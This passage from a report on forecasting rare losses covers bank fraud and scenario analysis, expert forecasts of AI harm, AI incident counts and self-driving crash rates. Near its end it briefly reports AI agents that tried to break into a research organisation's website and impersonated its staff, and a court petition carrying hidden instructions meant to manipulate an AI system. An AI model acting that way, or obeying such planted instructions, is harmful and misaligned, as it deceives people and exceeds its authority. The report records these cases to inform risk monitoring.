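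Société Générale provides a rare count of false alarms. After Kerviel's fraud, its inspectors searched the bank's trading businesses worldwide for staff who had made similar transactions or showed similar warning signs, such as taking little holiday, receiving letters from exchanges or having abnormal growth in profits. They examined 315 people and found nobody else who had used his methods. Including Kerviel, 0.3% of the people flagged (one in 316) had committed this kind of fraud. In his own division, the search flagged 179 other people, about one in eight of its 1,365 employees.

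The inspectors chose these signs knowing what Kerviel had done, so the figures probably overstate how well the signs would find the next fraud. But the inspectors looked only for his methods, so some of the 315 could have been doing something else wrong.

A group of banks could measure the false alarm rate without waiting for a disaster. If twenty banks recorded for five years whether the warning appeared, they would have 100 bank-years, almost certainly all without a disaster at the assumed rate. If the warning appeared in ten of them, the estimated false alarm rate would be 10%, with a standard error of about three percentage points. Estimating the share of disasters that the warning precedes would be much harder, because the banks would need to observe many disasters.

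### When a weak warning is worth checking

A 0.9% chance of disaster can still justify a check if the check is cheap. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 billion and a check would prevent half of such disasters. Each check would then save about $4.5 million on average. Asking a supposed counterparty whether a trade is real costs almost nothing, and this is how Société Générale finally exposed Kerviel. Closing a profitable trading desk for a month might cost more than $4.5 million, so the warning alone would not justify it.

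By the same reasoning, if a fraud as large as Kerviel's happened once in fifty years and a similar search flagged 316 people every year, the bank could spend about €310,000 checking each person and break even. This optimistically assumes the checks would always catch the fraud in time to avoid the whole loss, but interviewing a trader and verifying some trades should cost far less than €310,000.

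Several weak warnings can also add up to a strong one. In the worked example, a second, equally reliable and independent warning would raise the chance of disaster from 0.9% to 7.5%, and a third would raise it to 42%. The alerts about Kerviel were far from independent, because many came from the same few fictitious trades or the same portfolios, but nobody at the bank had them all in one place. The inspectors found that he varied his fictitious trades, so he seldom faced the same colleagues twice, and that control staff did not report anomalies to their superiors unless a procedure required it. Counting the alerts for each trader might have drawn attention to him months earlier.

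Staff are likely to stop taking checks seriously when they see more than a hundred false alarms for each real one. Société Générale's market risk team blamed recording problems for the anomalies, and for most traders that was probably the right explanation. Asking the trader was also a poor check, since a dishonest trader could answer as easily as an honest one. Confirmation from the counterparty would have taken little more effort and been much harder to fake.

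Case reports also help firms decide which indicators to record. Société Générale's inspectors found that the bank had no controls on cancelled or modified trades, trades with delayed start dates, or positions with a high nominal value. The SEC noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving its software with the orders entered. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. A firm can start collecting measures like these now and use the following years without large failures to learn how often each one gives a false alarm.

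Measures based on the last failure may miss the next one. The SEC criticised Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier incidents without adequately considering their root causes. OpenAI's sycophancy tests would probably not have caught the failures it saw in July 2026, which involved a different kind of model doing different work. An indicator from a case report therefore needs testing on later data, like any other KRI.

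## Expert scenarios and how accurate they are

Banks use scenario analysis to allow for kinds of failure they have never had. Experts estimate how often a severe event would happen and how much it would cost. Under the AMA, these estimates often counted for more than a bank's own losses.

### How a bank runs a scenario exercise

In 2008 supervisors surveyed 42 banks that used the AMA or were serious candidates for it. The results are in the Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009). Of the 42 banks, 38 held scenario workshops and 29 interviewed experts individually. Dutta and Babbel (2014), in *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital*, describe a typical workshop. Together the two sources show the usual steps:

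1. Choose an event. Risk managers often start from a loss at another bank. In Dutta and Babbel's example, an employee sells convertible securities and improperly promises to buy them back at a certain price. The market moves the wrong way, the bank has to honour the promise, and it loses $200 million.
2. Brief the experts, who are mostly business managers and risk managers. Thirty-eight banks used their own past losses at this stage, and 38 used losses from other banks.
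3. Ask whether something similar could happen here, how much it would cost and how often it would happen.
4. Challenge the answers. A risk control team did this at 39 banks and auditors at 35, but only 18 banks asked colleagues from the business to review the estimates.
5. Fit a distribution to the answers.
6. Combine it with the loss data.

Banks carry out the third step in different ways. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 9,687 scenarios from 65 banks. Thirty-four of these banks gave one amount and one frequency for each scenario. Thirteen estimated how often losses would fall in each of several size ranges, and eighteen estimated percentiles, such as the loss that only one event in a hundred would exceed.

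Suppose experts think a typical event would cost €5 million and one in a hundred would cost more than €80 million. A lognormal curve fitted to those two points implies that one event in a thousand would cost more than about €200 million. If the experts had said €160 million instead, the curve would give about €500 million. Few people can tell from experience whether the one-in-a-hundred event would cost €80 million or €160 million, but that twofold difference becomes a 2.5-fold difference in the one-in-a-thousand estimate.

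### How much weight judgement carried

Kim and Won cite the 2008 exercise for the share of capital that came directly from each of the AMA's four inputs. The shares are 31% for internal losses, 37% for external losses, 55% for scenarios and 11% for control factors, which add up to 134%. The Basel Committee's own table explains why:

| Input | Banks using it directly | Median share of capital at those banks | Range for the middle half of those banks |
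|---|---|---|---|
| Internal losses | 32 | 31% | 15% to 50% |
| External losses | 17 | 37% | 25% to 45% |
| Scenarios | 31 | 55% | 33% to 84% |
| Business environment and control factors | 10 | 11% | 5% to 18% |

Each percentage is the median among only the banks that gave that input direct weight. The four figures therefore do not describe any one bank and need not add up to 100%. Of the 42 banks, 36 supplied shares, and only 17 of those used external losses directly. If the Committee had counted the other 19 as zeros, the median for external losses would have been zero instead of 37%.

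Scenarios are still the largest input for many banks. Among banks that used them directly, they accounted for a median of 84% of capital in Japan and 33% in North America. The Japanese banks had few large losses of their own. Four banks based their models on scenarios alone.

Even these figures probably understate the role of judgement. Most banks that gave external losses no direct weight still showed them to their experts, who decided how relevant they were. Expert judgement was also the most common way to estimate how much different types of loss tend to occur together.

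### Biases that affect the estimates

People estimating an unfamiliar quantity tend to stay too close to the first number they see, a bias called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

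The volunteers could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Experts in a scenario workshop have better reason to stay close to the first number, since it is the size of a real loss at another bank. A workshop that opens with a $200 million loss may well produce higher estimates than one that opens with a $20 million loss, even if both concern the same weakness.

Recent and memorable events also seem more likely than they are, which is called availability bias. Of the 42 banks, 31 updated their scenarios after a major loss, which may have made this bias worse because the experts met when the event was freshest in their minds. An update at that point still makes sense if the loss revealed something new.

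Managers mostly have incentives to understate losses in their scenarios. Describing a costly scenario may increase the capital their business must hold, and may make them appear to admit weak controls. The Basel Committee reported that some banks had capped the size of losses or scenarios used in their capital calculations, and it asked those banks to justify the caps.

Experts' estimates also depend on how the question is asked. If experts have to spread probability over six ranges of loss, they tend towards giving each range a sixth. An expert who would otherwise give the top range 2% might give it 5%. The Committee's report says this bias makes people underestimate rare events, but a pull towards equal shares should raise small probabilities and lower large ones.

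Fewer than half the banks took explicit steps against any one of these biases. Seventeen addressed overconfidence, 14 addressed incentives, 13 addressed availability, 11 addressed anchoring, and 11 addressed the drift towards equal shares. Some biases raise the estimates and others lower them, so knowing that a scenario is biased is not enough to correct it.

The extreme cases in the figures banks submitted in 2008 may have been too mild. At the typical bank, the scenarios implied a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and above €194 million once in 1,000 years, according to the Basel Committee. The rarer loss was only 2.2 times larger. On a Pareto curve with α at 1.25, as in the earlier worked example, it would be 6.3 times larger. A ratio of 2.2 corresponds to α of about 2.9, a much thinner tail.

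Part of this comes from the format. At the 34 banks that gave one amount per scenario, the estimated loss could never exceed the largest amount listed, however rare the event. That limit is still a weakness in a method meant to extend the loss record.

Unauthorised trading was the most common internal fraud scenario, and the banks' estimates for their trading businesses ranged from €1 million to €1.2 billion. The highest estimate in the published range was about a quarter of the €4.9 billion that Société Générale lost to unauthorised trading in January 2008, a few months before supervisors sent out the survey. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the banks were much smaller and not all of them described their scenarios.

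### Combining scenarios with loss data

Banks' early attempts to put scenarios into their models often failed badly. Dutta and Babbel mention capital estimates as high as 1,000 times the total value of the firm, and they blame a mistake about frequency. If a bank has five years of loss data and its experts expect a $20 million loss once in ten years, adding that loss to the data treats it as something that happens once in five years. The error becomes very large when a bank adds many rare scenarios this way.

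Their own method borrows an idea from the pricing of financial options, called a change of measure, which means giving new probabilities to the same set of possible outcomes. It works as follows:

1. Fit frequency and severity distributions to the bank's own losses.
2. Write the scenario as a range of losses and a frequency, for instance one loss between $15 million and $25 million in ten years.
3. Simulate ten years of losses from the fitted distributions, and count how many fall in the range.
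4. If there are too few, draw extra losses from within the range until the number matches the scenario.
5. Fit the severity distribution again to the enlarged set and calculate the capital.
6. Repeat at least 10,000 times and take the median.

For the bank in the earlier worked example, whose once-in-1,000-years loss was estimated at $276 million, the fitted curve implies a loss between $15 million and $25 million about once in 56 years. Dutta and Babbel's method would add one such loss to most of the simulated ten-year periods, each of which contains about 200 losses, and raise the $276 million estimate to about $330 million. Adding the loss directly to the bank's five-year record would raise the estimate to about $430 million.

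Dutta and Babbel measure how far a scenario disagrees with the loss data by dividing the probability of the scenario's range after the adjustment by its probability before. They suggest that a very high ratio could mean the loss data are a poor guide, the scenario is nearly impossible, or the risk is uninsurable. A low ratio could mean the scenario adds nothing new.

That last reading can mislead, because a low ratio can hide a large disagreement between the experts and the curve. In the example the ratio is only about 1.13, but the new curve still implies such a loss about once in 49 years, while the experts said once in ten. The method makes the simulated data match the scenario, but one extra loss among 200 barely changes the curve.

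Dutta and Babbel tried the method on sixteen scenarios from a large financial institution. Five severity curves fitted its past losses acceptably. Including all sixteen scenarios raised the probability of the most severe one 2.7 times under the loglogistic curve and 34 times under the lognormal. They concluded that the loglogistic had the best predictive power for these scenarios. Predictive power here means agreement with what the experts said, so if the experts were wrong, the loglogistic was wrong too.

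The method can also only raise the estimate. If experts think an event is less likely than the loss data imply, Dutta and Babbel keep the estimate from the data. This is cautious, but if experts err in both directions, using only their upward errors will make the estimate too high. The method also needs a good loss record, so it cannot run on scenarios alone.

Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data and Expert Opinions*, used Bayesian inference instead, which lets expert opinion move an estimate in either direction. As a simplified example, suppose a bank has had one large fraud in ten years. Other banks average 0.5 a year, and the analyst treats that average as worth four years of the bank's own data. Together that makes 3 frauds in 14 years, or 0.21 a year. If the bank's experts say 0.6 a year and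 their opinion is worth two years of data, the estimate rises to 0.26. If their opinion is worth ten years, the estimate is 0.38.

Someone therefore has to decide how much data an expert's opinion is worth, and the sensible way is to look at how accurate the experts have been.

### Has anyone checked the scenarios against later losses?

No one appears to have published a test of banks' scenarios against later losses, although Basel II required each bank to compare its scenarios with actual losses over time. The closest is a Basel Committee comparison of scenarios with past losses. At banks using the advanced measurement approach (AMA), the scenarios implied about 640 losses of €1 million or more a year for every €1 trillion of gross income, while the banks had recorded about 816. At other banks, the scenarios implied 993 and the records showed 288.

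The closer match between estimates and past losses at AMA banks may reflect better methods, as the Committee suggested. But most banks had shown their experts the same loss records before asking for estimates, so a match partly reflects what the experts had already seen.

Condamin's *A pilot project for peer benchmarking of operational risk scenarios* describes how eight US banks compared their scenarios by breaking each one into exposure, the chance of the event occurring and its impact, and then comparing the parts. This can reveal an odd assumption made by one bank, but not an error that all eight share.

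There are enough scenarios that a proper test of their accuracy should be feasible. If the 9,687 scenarios from 2008 had an average frequency of once in fifty years, the banks should have expected about 194 of the events to happen in the following year. Estimates of the once-in-100-years loss would take longer to check. Across 65 banks, about 6.5 such losses should occur in ten years, so 20 would strongly suggest that the estimates were too low, unless one shared cause had produced most of them. Supervisors had both the scenarios and the loss records, but they anonymised the data before pooling them, so outsiders cannot match scenarios to losses. Banks that revise a scenario after a large loss would also need to keep the old version so that it could be scored.

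To learn faster whose judgement to trust, analysts in engineering and other fields ask each expert some extra questions whose answers the analysts already know, then give more weight to the experts who did well. In 26 of 33 studies carried out after 2006, this weighting beat a simple average of the experts on questions the analysts had not used to set the weights. The Actuary's *Calculated Risk* recommends a similar process for operational risk, with scored questions and separate estimates from each person. A bank could ask its experts how many frauds above €1 million a group of banks had last year. Bad answers would be a reason to give an expert less weight, though an expert who answered well might still misjudge a once-in-1,000-years loss.

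### Expert forecasts of severe AI harm

Forecasters of AI disasters have almost no loss record to adjust, so they must rely on judgement even more than banks did. Work by the non-profit SaferAI is the closest to a bank's scenario analysis. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, with each attack divided into steps. The researchers estimated how an AI system with a given score on hacking tests would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Some estimates came from human experts in a Delphi study, in which people answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Others came from language models playing the part of experts. A simulation combined the results.

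Breaking an attack into steps helps because some steps, such as a successful phishing message, happen often enough for researchers to check the estimate. But the errors multiply. If each of the four factors is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the final figure will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. Estimates from language models probably add less information than they seem to, since the models may make the same mistakes.

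In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts forecast disasters, debated their forecasts for months and revised them. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that by 2100 AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert gave 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

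Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, underestimated it more. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with better short-term records did not have clearly different views about long-term risk.

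The same timing problem affected a study of biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that it already had. If so, by their own estimates, the risk was five times higher than they had thought when they answered. They also thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and putting stronger safeguards on models would bring it back down to 0.4%.

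Only the forecast about what AI could do has been tested so far. The forecasts of harm will take far longer to test, because even fifty years without an epidemic of the kind forecast would be only 1.8 times as likely under a true annual risk of 0.3% as under one of 1.5%.

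## What AI incident counts can forecast

Anyone can check a forecast of next year's AI incident count within a year or two, while it may take decades to find out whether an expert was right about a rare disaster. Several organisations publish such counts, and at least two groups of researchers have projected them to 2030. The counts depend on journalists, editors and software as well as on AI systems, so it matters how each organisation compiles its count.

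### Where the counts come from

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group all the news reports about an event under one numbered incident. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. By mid-November 2026 the newest entry on the database's home page was number 1828. The total number of incidents is probably close to that, although editors may have merged or dropped a few.

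Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The yearly total never reached 100 before 2022.

Incident counts depend heavily on what the database's editors look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, and at least fifteen concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton, the database's editor, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searched local news for earlier ones. The search improved the record of Kosovo, but it doesn't show whether Kosovo has more incidents than its neighbours.

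Editors also add many incidents long after they happened. Of the first 122 incidents in that batch, 47 happened before 2026, one as early as 2020. Counts by date of entry therefore differ a lot from counts by date of event, which keep growing for years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years change.

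The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead. It gets its material from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next:

1. The software selects events with AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition". There are about 1,000 a day.
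2. A small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model adds details such as the country and the type of harm.
5. The software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

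The OECD's description says in one place that about ten events a day get through, and in another that about thirty do. Stanford HAI reports an average of 326 a month, which would fit the lower figure.

The public page of the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026. Five of its eight entries for that day were hazards, including a speech by the head of the British intelligence service MI6 about the dangers of AI, a warning about human extinction from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency company Binance set up to protect against AI-driven attacks on encryption. The total therefore rises when prominent people talk about AI risk, even if no AI system has done anything.

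The previous day's entries included two about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Another entry described a scam in Taiwan that bank staff had stopped before the victim lost any money. The model labelled it an incident, although the OECD counts near misses as hazards.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between their counts is no evidence that either is right. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), language models classify the database's reports along five taxonomies, and a pilot study compared eight models with expert reviewers. AIAAIC is an independent collection that also covers controversies over AI, algorithms and automation, so its totals are not comparable with those of the database or the OECD.

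### Two projections to 2030

In November 2025 a team from an AI forecasting hackathon published a forecast of the AI Incident Database's yearly totals. It used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. In simplified form, the model is:

ln(expected incidents) = a + b × year + c × years since 2021

The last term is zero before 2021 and lets growth speed up afterwards. Because the left side is a logarithm, the expected count grows by a constant percentage each year. The team gave recent years more weight and adjusted the results so the total could not fall. A separate model divided each total among seven kinds of risk, such as misinformation and misuse.

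The forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 45% a year, with a 90% range for 2030 of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The team described this as an increase of 6 to 11 times, which compares 2030 with its 2024 figure of 215 incidents. The increase from its 2025 forecast is 4 to 8 times.

The team also ran an out-of-sample test, which neither of Curti and Migueis's bank studies included. For each year from 2022 to 2024, it fitted the model to earlier years only and forecast the next one. Here are those forecasts, followed by the ones for 2025 and 2026:

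| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 7% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 19% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 5% |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 | 17% |
| 2026 | 438 | Not yet known | |

The model's average error over the three test years was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple rule that took the average of the previous three years and scaled it up by recent growth. But the simple rule was closer in both 2022 and 2023. The model had a lower average error only because it was much closer in 2024.

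The test is also easier than it looks. The team placed the change of trend in 2021 after seeing how fast the count grew in the following years, which a forecaster at the end of 2021 could not have known. It then widened the model's uncertainty ranges until all three test years fell inside them, so that result is not independent evidence of accuracy. The test also covers forecasts one year ahead, while the headline result is for 2030.

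The forecast for 2025 was too low, although it should have been the easiest because the team could use the incidents already recorded that year. Booth (2026) reported in *Time* that the database had passed its 2024 total by October. The forecast and the outcome come from slightly different counts. For 2024 the team had 215 incidents and Stanford HAI had 233, perhaps because the team counted only incidents with a risk label. Comparing growth rates removes most of this problem. The team forecast a rise of 40%, and the recorded rise was 55%.

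Even the count of 362 incidents for 2025 is probably out of date. At least 37 of the incidents that editors added between May and July 2026 happened in 2025, so that year's total is now likely to be about 400. The model has forecast too few incidents for all four years so far.

The evidence for 2026 is only indirect. Atherton reported that the database had reached number 1361 by the end of January 2026, which means editors added about 467 incidents between then and mid-November. At that pace, they would add about 590 in a full year, well above the forecast of 438. But if only 60% of the additions are events from 2026, as in the batch from May to July, the figure would be about 360, and editors will add more 2026 events in later years. The 2026 count could still end up above or below the forecast.

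Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, projected the OECD's monthly counts instead. They used exponential smoothing, which extends a series from its past values and gives recent ones the most weight. Their data ran from January 2018, when there were about 20 incidents and hazards a month, to October 2024, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. They set out three scenarios:

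- In the worst case, the count passes 2,500 a month by 2030, which they associate with unchecked adoption of AI.
- In the average case, it reaches about 1,000 a month, with regulation slowing the growth.
- In the best case, it falls after 2025 under strong regulation and may end up below the level of 2024.

Exponential smoothing does not use regulation as an input, so the descriptions are interpretations of a high, a middle and a low curve. The range is so wide that few outcomes would contradict it, and Cebrian and colleagues did not test the method on held-back months.

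The lower counts since then probably reflect a change in method much more than any fall in harm. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, about half the earlier peak, which resembles the best case. But the OECD replaced its classifier in November 2024, a month after the projection's data end, and began relabelling the older entries with the new method.

The old classifier may have let in many false cases. OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that 89% of the examples it flagged in a test were AI incidents. However, 245 of the 339 test examples were real incidents, while under the current method only about one in a hundred AI news events is an incident or hazard. If the old classifier caught 90% of real incidents and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else, then out of 1,000 events it would flag nine real incidents and about ten false ones, so more than half of its entries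 would be wrong. Nobody can now score Cebrian and colleagues' projection fairly, because the OECD no longer produces the series they projected.

### Why a rising count can hide a falling rate of harm

A correct forecast of the count would still leave open whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because the count also depends on use and the reporting rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for reported incidents gives:

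change in harm per use = change in records / (change in use × change in reporting rate)

Suppose records triple while use quadruples and the reporting rate rises by half. Harm per use has changed by a factor of 3/(4 × 1.5), or 0.5, so it has halved. Different assumptions about use and reporting turn the same tripling into very different conclusions:

| Change in use | Change in reporting rate | Change in harm per use |
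|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.5 times | Halved |
| 4 times | None | Down by a quarter |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | None |
| 2 times | None | Up by half |
| 1.5 times | None | Doubled |

The 55% rise in the database's incident count in 2025 has the same range of possible interpretations. If the reporting rate stayed constant and use of AI grew by more than 55%, harm per use fell. Growth in use alone could also explain the whole increase.

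Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to estimate harm and use separately. An analyst first writes a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two successive periods and puts the result into one of four groups:

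- Escalating: harm per use is rising, and use is steady or rising.
- Mitigating: use is rising, but harm per use is not.
- Concentrating: use is falling, but harm per use is not.
- Receding: harm per use is falling, and use is steady or falling.

The worked example would be labeled "mitigating" because use has quadrupled and harm per use has halved. This label describes the system's safety, not the burden on society. Total harm has doubled, so the people responsible for treating victims would see the situation getting worse.

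Mengesha and colleagues let the analyst decline to classify a trend when the estimates are too uncertain, as they are likely to be often. Suppose each of the four estimates (harm and use in each of two years) has a 95% range from half to twice the stated value. If their errors are independent, the 95% range for the change in harm per use is from a quarter to four times the estimate. An apparent halving could then be anything from a fall of almost 90% to a doubling. The range is narrower if the same error affects both years. A database that misses nine cases in ten every year still gives the right trend, which is a good reason to compare periods rather than estimate absolute rates.

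Their own example shows how quickly reporting can change. They asked in how many conversations about suicide or self-harm between US users and chatbots the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database they found two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025. They then estimated how many cases each incident covered, and the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase must come from a few entries that each describe many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Such cases could have been just as common in 2024, before the company published anything about them.

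### Placing incidents in phases

Public health agencies faced a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. They did not know how many people were infected, because testing varied and reports arrived late, but governments still had to act. Agencies therefore classified the state of an outbreak without measuring it exactly. Abraham and colleagues propose doing the same for each type of AI incident, with six phases:

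1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, although some may have happened.
2. Rare occurrence: there are scattered cases.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents are growing faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate is steady and high, and countermeasures have had little effect.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
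6. Rare and mitigated: controls work and incidents are infrequent.

Each phase has a suggested response, from watching for early cases to audits and mandatory reporting. A panel of experts would choose the phase after looking at the incident count, corrected where possible for late reports, media attention and how much AI is used.

Abraham and colleagues wanted people to make the final decision because their statistical method did poorly on its own. For self-driving cars, the phases it derived from the AI Incident Database matched those from official collision reports hardly more often than chance.

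Their other case covers 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025 involving deepfakes, for which no official record exists. To estimate use, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars, or user bookmarks, given to eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They halved the weight of each star every two years. To allow for media attention, they used the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They then estimated the number of incidents expected from use and attention, and looked for sudden changes in the difference between the expected and recorded numbers.

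They found a lasting jump in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. The adjusted level stayed higher for all 43 remaining months without a further outbreak, and they classified deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated. The jump remained when they varied several settings, including the rate at which old stars lost value.

Those checks do not test whether stars are a good measure of use. Criminals can make deepfakes with commercial apps, whose users leave no stars on GitHub. If such use grew faster than the stars did, wider use would look like greater risk. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to have come out too late, in 2023. In March 2022, a fake video of the Ukrainian president surrendering appeared and received enormous attention, which may have led journalists to look for more deepfakes.

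The choice of phase was also partly a judgement. The rules of the six-phase version put deepfakes in "endemic and mitigated", because the level was moderate and declining slightly. Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the problem at its source. Their argument is reasonable, but a regulator might respond quite differently to the two labels. Abraham and colleagues also made the decision themselves, so the case does not show whether a panel of experts would agree on a phase, or whether two panels would choose the same one.

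A phase describes an incident type's current state, so to make a forecast, a panel would also have to estimate how likely the type is to move to another phase. The proposal includes a table for these probabilities, but its published numbers are hypothetical. Panels could start recording their estimates now, and after a few years someone could compare them with what happened. For deepfakes, however, the comparison would rely on the same indirect measures of use and attention.

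Public judgements based on news coverage can also produce more coverage, which then enters collections like the OECD's. In early 2026 Atherton wrote on the database's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud had become a default business model. Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale". Abraham and colleagues took this as a sign of how much the public wants such judgements.

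### What the counts are good for

A single well-documented record can prove that a kind of failure is possible, whatever the reporting rate. One incident added in 2026 involved a petition to a Brazilian labour court that contained hidden instructions intended to manipulate an AI system. In another, AI agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. A developer that had never considered either failure could start testing for it straight away.

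The more often a new kind of failure happens, the more likely a database is to record it. If each case independently has a 1% chance of being recorded, the chance of at least one record is 63% after 100 cases and 95% after 300. Counts should therefore reveal common failures fairly early, but a rare one could go unrecorded for years unless it was dramatic enough for the press to cover. Databases of bank losses compiled from press reports have the same gap.

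Accurate incident records also set a minimum count. If six suicides are well documented, at least six happened, even if nobody knows how many more there were. An insurer or regulator can use this minimum to reject a claim that the harm never happens, but not to set a price.

Changes in the mix of incidents are somewhat more informative than changes in the total, because a rise in reporting that applies equally to every type doesn't affect the mix. In the hackathon team's data, malicious use rose from 39 incidents in 2023 to 83 in 2024, which accounted for two thirds of the total increase. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly sorts news reports into fourteen themes and separates those with a growing share of coverage from those with a shrinking or intermittent share. But reporting rarely changes equally for every type. If editors spend a month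 searching for deepfakes, for example, the share of deepfakes will rise.

A count forecast directly predicts only the number of records, but that is useful to a regulator that must read every report and decide how many staff to hire. Its workload is the same whether the reports come from more harm or better reporting. Cebrian and colleagues wrote mainly about this problem. Besides making their projection, they simulated a regulator with too many reports and compared handling them in order of arrival, at random, by priority, or by priority with a spread across types of risk. The two methods that used priority dealt with more of the severe risks but tended to neglect problems that ordinary users reported. Users who get no response may stop reporting, so the regulator's choices could lower the reporting rate and make next year's count harder to interpret.

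## Self-driving cars, where use is measured

Among AI applications, self-driving cars have the records most like bank loss data. The AI Incident Database depends largely on what journalists notice, but American regulators require companies to report crashes, and at least one large operator publishes how many miles its cars drive. Dividing crashes by miles gives a rate of harm per unit of use.

### What companies have to report

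The main federal rule is an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. It applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators. It covers cars that do all the driving themselves under certain conditions, such as Waymo's robotaxis, and also Level 2 driver assistance, which a human must supervise at all times. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out which crashes count if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact:

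| Crash | Self-driving cars | Level 2 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the car crashed alone or hit something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
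| Smaller damage, if another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The company has five days to report a crash after hearing of it from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not checked the claim. The $1,000 limit works like a bank's collection threshold. It was added in the 2025 amendment, so a fall in minor crash reports after that year would not show that the cars had become safer.

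NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on self-driving cars and 3,700 on Level 2 cars. It does not ask for mileage or near misses, and in May 2026 it declined to add them because of the extra work for companies. Without mileage, the federal data alone cannot be used to calculate incidents per mile. NHTSA describes its reporting order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparison between systems.

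Rules that California adopted on 28 April require companies to report miles driven, collisions, system failures, hard braking, and cases where a driverless car gets stuck, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state is phasing in some of these rules. Since July, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

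### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same places. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers |
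|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
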